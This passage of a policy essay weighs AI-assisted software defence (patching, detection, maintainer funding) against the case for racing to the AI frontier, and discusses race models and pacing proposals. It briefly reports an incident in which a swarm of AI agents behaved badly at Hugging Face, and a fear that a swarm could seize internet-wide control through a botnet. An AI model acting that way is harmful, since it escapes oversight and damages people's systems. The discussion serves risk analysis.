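Attackers could use the same kind of scan. A map of the code that runs before login would help them decide where to search for flaws, and a list of conflicting settings would suggest which servers to test. The repairs reveal less than an ordinary patch. They show an attacker which code used to be exposed, but the attacker still has to find a flaw in it.

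Some code has to stay within attackers' reach, such as the password check that a server accepting passwords must run for everyone who connects. Linuxiac's *OpenSSH 10.6p2 Released to Fix Critical Password Authentication Bypass* reports that OpenSSH released an urgent update in November for a flaw that could let attackers bypass this check on certain Linux systems. The cause was outside OpenSSH, so tidying up OpenSSH's own code would not have removed it. According to Root.cz's *OpenSSH 10.6p2 řeší kritickou zranitelnost systémů s musl libc*, the developers advised switching off password logins on affected systems immediately. Administrators who had already replaced password logins with cryptographic keys were protected before they learned of the flaw.

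Restricting access can also cause problems for users who relied on the exposed feature. In Anthropic's study, Claude built a version of each program with the proposed default restrictions, which had to produce the same results as the original on the project's own tests and an additional set. If a restriction would have changed how the program behaved under other settings, Claude left the decision to a person.

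### Faster updates, better alarms and paid maintainers

Faster updating does little to help attackers unless they take over the update system itself. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* reports that self-replicating malicious packages spread through open source package registries in the Shai-Hulud attack of September 2025 and the Miasma attack of June 2026. A company that installs every update within an hour would install a malicious one within an hour too. Companies therefore need to verify where an update came from, but this may fail if the attacker has stolen a maintainer's account.

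Faster updates don't help with industrial equipment and internet-connected appliances that may be impossible to patch, as Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) points out. Intrusion detection can help protect these devices, and it can also catch someone who logs in with a stolen password. Its main weakness is false alarms. Suppose a company records a million logins a day, ten of them hostile. Its detector catches nine of the ten but also flags 0.1% of the innocent logins, so the security team gets about 1,009 alarms, of which nine are real. If the system blocked every flagged user, it would lock out about 1,000 legitimate users a day. An AI agent that investigated each alarm and dismissed 95% of the false ones would leave the team with about 59 to examine.

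daily.dev's summary of Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) includes agents of this kind among the company's recommendations, along with removing systems that nobody needs. Attackers would gain more from a good detector than from a good update tool, because they could rehearse against a copy until it stopped noticing them. Suppliers can make this harder by running the detector on their own servers and changing its rules often.

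Paying maintainers gives attackers no tool. The Atlantic Council argues that programmes will probably fail if they only find and report flaws, without considering whether projects can respond. It recommends assessing each project's health, for example whether its maintainers come from more than one organisation and whether it uses automated security tools. The $100 million that IFP wants for rewriting code would support about 130 maintainers for five years, assuming each is paid $150,000 a year. They could review translated code, add missing checks and deal with reports of flaws. But funders need to be careful about whom they support, since the person behind the XZ Utils backdoor had seemed to be a helpful contributor.

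### Which measures need frontier models?

The figures below are rough, and they leave out the cost of getting users to adopt the result.

| Measure | Cost | Time to effect | AI needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rewriting in Rust | About $1 a line in IFP's plan | 3–5 years | Public models for small programs, stronger ones for large programs |
| Formal verification | About 20 person-years for seL4 | Years without AI | None, though models could write much of the proof |
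| Less reachable code | A scan and the maintainers' review | Under two months between OpenSSH's two releases | A model that can trace code, or none for switching off unused features |
| Faster updates | Staff time and occasional faulty updates | Days on managed computers, sometimes never on old equipment | None |
| Detection | Software and people to investigate alarms | Weeks or months | Public models can help sort alarms |
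| Paid maintainers | About $150,000 a year each (assumed) | Months | None |

Large-scale rewriting is the defensive work that most plausibly needs better models. IFP advises against spending heavily on special translation software because it expects general AI progress to solve some of the difficulties. TechInformed reports that partners in Project Glasswing already use Mythos Preview to rebuild old programs in memory-safe languages. This is a good defensive use of a frontier model, but it requires skill in careful programming, not the ability to break into systems.

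Anthropic had access to its own models for the OpenSSH work, and it plans to add the method to OSS Scanner, which uses its strongest models. A weaker model might miss more unnecessary code, but developers could test its suggestions in the same way. Maintainers can also make a server reject contradictory settings, or warn the administrator who chose them, without waiting for a new model.

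## Does the defensive case justify racing to the frontier?

Defenders might want better models to rewrite old software and to find flaws that today's models miss. Some people conclude that developers should race to build each new frontier model before a rival does.

### The argument for racing

The argument for racing starts from the claim that one company's restraint doesn't stop a capability from arriving. If somebody will soon build a model that can break into most of the world's software, the only open question is who has it first. A careful developer would give it to defenders and help repair shared code before anyone else caught up. With a year's lead, that developer could spend four months on testing and repairs without being overtaken, which it could not do with a lead of two weeks.

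Few people hold every part of this view. Goldstein comes close when he warns that the American lead is shrinking. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gave a version of it in a November lecture. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) describes the October rush to repair core internet software as one of a series. Ball expects each new capability to set off an urgent effort to put it to good use before malicious actors exploit it. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and counts defence against cyber threats among the benefits.

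In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains why Anthropic, the company he runs, works at the frontier. He thinks a leading company can lead its competitors to adopt safer practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top", and that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also expects well-built models to be among the best defences against careless or malicious ones. But he denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, and he admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

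The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the denial does little to help Anthropic's case. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the company draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as well as a race to better safety. He adds that a company can set a good example from second place, which Amodei partly concedes. Anthropic's stated reasons are therefore a better argument for staying near the frontier than for advancing it.

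An episode in early December shows how much a lead might help. US security agencies issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity, and the government and eight large technology companies urged a rapid move to post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, warns that AI will produce attacks nobody had considered, and that some could be terrifying if closed American models had no large lead. A lead can provide a warning in such a case, but organisations usually need years to replace their encryption, so a few months' warning would cover only the start of the work.

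### A simple model of the head start

Suppose attackers get a capability *L* months after defenders do, and defenders need *R* months to repair the flaws it reveals. Defenders finish in time if *L* is at least *R*. Otherwise users are exposed for *R* − *L* months.

Repair time depends on how well people have prepared. They can use the months before *t* to pay maintainers, switch on automatic updates and find forgotten servers. For illustration, repairs in the table take 14 months without preparation, and half a month less for each month of preparation.

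| Scenario | Defenders get it | Attackers get it | Head start (*L*) | Repair time (*R*) | Months exposed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Present pace | Month 12 | Month 18 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Everyone six months faster | Month 6 | Month 12 | 6 | 11 | 5 |
| Everyone six months slower | Month 18 | Month 24 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Only the leader six months faster | Month 6 | Month 18 | 12 | 11 | 0 |
| Only the leader nine months slower | Month 21 | Month 18 | −3 | 3.5 | 6.5 |

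When everyone speeds up, the head start stays at six months, but the exposure grows from two months to five because people have had less time to prepare. If preparation made no difference, the exposure would still last two months but start sooner. When everyone slows down, the defenders finish in time.

The five cases give both sides of the debate some support. Racing works if the leader speeds up and attackers don't. The worst case is the one where the leader alone slows down for nine months, because attackers then get the capability three months before defenders. A shorter delay would do less harm. If the leader alone waited six weeks, and no other company could supply defenders in the meantime, the exposure would rise from two months to two and three-quarters.

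In this example, racing reduces exposure only if attackers speed up by less than half as much as the leader does. The one-half threshold depends on an invented figure for how much time preparation saves. If preparation saved less, the case for racing would be stronger. It might save less, because Murphy and Stone expect most companies to spend more on security only after an attack. If they are right, many companies would not use a slower year to prepare.

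### Do attackers speed up with the leader?

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* examines a version of this question for Chinese laboratories, which release many of the strongest open-weight models. It estimates that they are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American work. The larger figure relies mainly on an estimate by IFP. Leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as Chinese ones, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months, and IFP estimates that distillation halves that lead.

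ChinaTalk prefers the term "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. A laboratory a few months behind can buy the same training data and practice tasks for much less, adopt methods that others have shown to work, and hear about promising ideas. It may also benefit from stolen secrets. A faster leader gives such followers better material sooner, so a good part of any gain from racing goes to them.

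By the same reasoning, slowing down is less dangerous than the last row of the table suggests. If American laboratories finish a model but wait six months before releasing it publicly, followers also wait about six months for something new to copy. ChinaTalk expects this to preserve the lead and perhaps widen it. Limits on computing power, or on using AI to do AI research, would shorten the lead but probably not eliminate it. Sixteen is four doublings, so if the 13 months are spread evenly across them, halving American computing power would shorten the lead by a little over three months.

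Staged access already delays public release in this way without making defenders wait. Preventing copying altogether would help even more. With a head start of 13 months instead of six, the defenders in the table would finish with five months to spare at the present pace, without anyone training a stronger model sooner.

Developers have made some progress in preventing distillation. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests that new safeguards have cut the data harvested by distillers by 90–99%. OpenAI says testers who tried to recover its models' hidden reasoning succeeded 54% of the time before its changes and less than 1% afterwards. However, Anthropic expects copiers to find ways round the safeguards, and resellers in China already offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries. Even when the reasoning is hidden, copiers can still see much of an agent's work,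 including the code it writes, which they can check by running tests. That is a serious weakness for cyber defence, because writing an exploit is a kind of programming.

Racing would most lengthen the lead over an attacker that copies nothing, such as a state that trains its own models in secret. But ChinaTalk estimates that the leader would already be more than a year ahead of a Chinese laboratory that had to work alone. That lead is far longer than the 114 days a slow PHP-style repair takes, so extra months would matter mainly for the backlog and for equipment that takes years to replace. The estimate could be wrong about a secret programme, because outsiders cannot measure one.

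### "Racing to the Precipice"

The best-known model of an AI race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), is about accidents rather than attackers. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, set by chance between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

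The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each losing team, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, and one team cuts its precautions by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it has added a risk of *ε*. The gain and the loss balance when

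*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*),

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. Two fully hostile teams with *μ* = 1 would each choose a safety level of one half, so disaster would follow half the time. The table applies the paper's formulas for this and two other cases, all with *μ* = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if no capabilities are known | If each team knows only its own | If all are public |
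| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In this model, more teams and more hostility between them both make disaster more likely, although extra teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. The risk falls as *μ* rises, because capability then matters more and teams gain less by cutting corners. With two hostile teams and all capabilities public, doubling *μ* lowers the risk from 67% to 42%.

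In this model, teams' knowledge of one another's progress is harmful because a leader that knows it is just ahead of a hostile rival takes almost no precautions. When everything is public, the leader's safety level is Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the second-place team and *e* is the enmity between teams. This supports one part of the case for racing, the claim that a comfortable lead leaves room for caution. It doesn't support speeding everyone up, because Δ stays the same if every team's capability rises by the same amount.

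Cyber defence differs from Armstrong's model in several ways. The model has a single race, while software flaws produce a series of smaller contests that a company can lose one month and win the next. Only the winner can cause harm in the model, but a criminal can use an AI system from the developer in fifth place if its weights are public. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that disaster hurts all the firms equally in the model. A cyberattack mostly hurts people who haven't installed the fix, and some of that harm is avoidable whichever developer leads. A patch for Linux also protects a rival's servers, so a winner can share part of its prize without losing much.

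The model's biggest omission for this question is time. Its result depends only on the teams' order and their precautions, not on repairs or preparation, so a race that takes one year is as risky as the same race over ten.

Later papers disagree about whether a large enough danger would stop a race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), fear of coming second keeps players racing however large the shared catastrophe is. A player who is sure that a rival will go ahead may feel that its own choice won't affect whether the disaster happens, and so ignore the disaster when deciding whether to race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that certainty. Supporters of racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI) see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. The paper replies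 that racing makes an opponent more likely to race and leaves less time for caution and for society to adapt. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) goes further, arguing that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

The fatalistic argument for racing, that a rival will build the technology anyway, is weaker for cyber defence than for an uncontrollable AI. A country that expects its rival to build a powerful hacking model can still reduce its own losses by repairing its software, without first building such a model itself.

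### What would a stronger model add?

Maintainers already have more findings than they can handle. Suppose they can repair 100 flaws before attackers catch up, and their current model has found 300, of which attackers would use 30. If the maintainers can't tell which 30, they will repair about ten of them. A stronger model lengthens the list to 900 flaws, of which attackers would use 45. Still choosing at random, the maintainers now repair about five of those 45.

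If a model could list first the flaws that attackers want, the maintainers would fix all 30 of them on the shorter list or all 45 on the longer one. The stronger model would then lead to 15 more of these flaws being fixed. While repair is the bottleneck, better ranking should therefore take priority over more discovery.

Stronger models may help rank flaws because they build more working exploits, which are useful for ranking, although Claude's inflated severity ratings have not helped much. But a developer could train an existing model on maintainers' past decisions to rank flaws the way they do, without building a new frontier model.

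People also disagree about how much older or cheaper models miss. Cloudflare found that other frontier models caught a fair number of the bugs that Mythos Preview found, and an open-weight model came top in a test on small web applications. This evidence suggests that defenders could do much of the work with existing models. The counterargument is that stronger models keep finding serious flaws that earlier ones missed, as OpenAI's two Linux runs suggest. Kimi K3's failure to exploit Chrome's JavaScript engine also supports this argument.

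The case for racing has a problem however good weaker models are at finding flaws. If they find almost as many as a new frontier model, the new model adds little. If they miss many, attackers using them will miss those flaws too, and the flaws become urgent only when attackers get a better model, which racing makes happen sooner. Some flaws are exceptions, because a human expert may find one that a weak model can't, and a government may already have an exploit for it. Fixing those flaws earlier is a real gain, provided a maintainer has time to do it.

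### The turn towards pacing

By August 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face and OpenAI's first pauses, there was a lull at the AI frontier. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared it to a caution flag in motor racing, when drivers slow down behind a safety car. No formal agreement required laboratories to slow down, but the White House had a plan to vet frontier models before wide release, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed a standards body to test them. Employees of frontier laboratories had also published an open letter on pacing, which means advancing slowly enough for safety work to keep up.

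On 12 September the head of Anthropic adopted the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), giving two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, after the Hugging Face incident, Amodei worried that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

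He proposed that independent evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies coordinate their pace, and that governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman backed pacing and accepted that it would have a downside. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that the only step Anthropic promised to take alone was letting evaluators in. For competitors to coordinate their pace, the US government would have to exempt them from antitrust law.

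Even this plan includes part of the case for racing. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes Amodei as wanting to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible", so that they have room to slow down. He supports export controls for this reason. Limits on a rival's chips lengthen *L* by moving the attackers' date back, without reducing anyone's preparation time.

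Some enthusiasts for fast progress have also come to support pacing. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, sums up his view as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI." OpenAI's experience gives this some support, since the accident at Hugging Face led to pauses that more careful testing might have avoided.

Anthropic went further on 30 November, this time alone. It had postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its general abilities, from November to January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the delay of at least six weeks is meant to improve alignment and the protection of the weights, and that Anthropic will extend it if those aren't ready. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will also wait 14 days before using it for research meant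 to make the next generation more capable. Amodei wants a law that makes this wait 60 to 90 days for everyone and lets a regulator extend it.

Neither measure takes a model away from defenders. Once Anthropic has confirmed that internal use is safe, it can use a new model for security research, including searching for flaws, during the 14 days. Delaying the next model postpones the discovery of any flaws it would find. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A six-week delay would use up about 12–23% of such a lead if Chinese laboratories didn't slow down too.

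The same day, OpenAI proposed limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people, but insisted that development continue. A week earlier its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested that laboratories coordinate a slowdown using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*). In Armstrong's model, sharing such figures would make the race more dangerous, because a leader would see how close its rivals were. But that model assumes that the teams can't make agreements. Armstrong and his co-authors suggest agreements and greater trust as ways to reduce the danger, and companies would struggle to agree on a limit without a way to measure it.

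A limit on perplexity would be a poor way to restrain cyber skill in particular, because a laboratory could stay within it and still produce a model that is much better at cyberattacks. Step-by-step reasoning can make a model far more capable without improving its perplexity score, and special training in hacking could do the same.

Slowing frontier AI development would do little for software security unless people used the time to hire more maintainers and improve updates. If repairs continued at the autumn pace, maintainers would fix roughly 130 of the flaws on Anthropic's dashboard in six weeks and 2,300, just over half of the backlog, in two years.

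### Risks outside software

A frontier model trained for cyber defence also gains other abilities. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that gains in biology, physics and mathematics have been similar to those in programming. He lists bioterrorism, economic disruption and loss of control among the dangers. The patch gap could be far worse in biology than in software, because nobody can send a vaccine to every person overnight.

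Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong, if researchers use the time to study the models they have. He argues that a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Racing to the frontier for the sake of defence would use up some of the extra time he hopes to gain.

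Even a small added risk could outweigh the benefit to defenders. If racing raised the chance of a $300 billion disaster by one percentage point, the expected cost would be $3 billion, three times the value of the subsidised access that OpenAI promised when PHP released its fixes. Both the damage and the added chance are guesses, and supporters of racing would count the losses that earlier repairs might prevent as a further benefit. But they also have to count the danger from the whole model, since a developer can't train only its ability to patch software.

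The opposing risk is that a less careful developer takes the lead. According to Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei defended racing in his January 2026 essay, arguing that others would go ahead regardless. By November Amodei still considered a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, but he was willing to give up some speed. ChinaTalk's estimates suggest that American laboratories can slow down somewhat without losing their lead, especially if they delay releases and make copying harder.

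### Companies that sell the capability and the protection

Anthropic and OpenAI sell the newest AI models and run programmes that introduce them to security teams, so they profit if customers believe that AI makes attacks far more dangerous and that only the newest models can stop them. Their warnings may still be right, and outside tests by AISI and Epoch AI support some of them. But a company that sells scans tends to notice problems that more scanning solves, and it has less commercial reason to pay maintainers' salaries, which brings in few customers.

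Critics see a commercial motive in pacing too. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, says the word "frontier" serves to keep competitors out. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, similarly complained that rules only rich laboratories can afford to follow would let those laboratories write them. Amodei's principles would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which protects small firms from the cost but would still burden a newcomer when it became a serious rival.

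The timing of Anthropic's training delay also attracted suspicion. The company raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), and announced the delay 11 days later. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the company's prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already disclosed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors. Anthropic also released new models on 9 November, so the delay had not interrupted its sales. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, though an index was adding the stock that day and funds had to buy it.

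The prospectus is also evidence that the delay was real, because a false statement there carries legal risk, as Tech Trenches accepts. In it, the company warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Tech Trenches's complaint about verification is stronger, because no outsider saw the original schedule or can tell when the work is finished. Evaluators with an employee's access could check both. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with some, and he promised in September that they could publish their conclusions without the company's editorial control. A report from them on the January decision would be more informative than another essay from either company.
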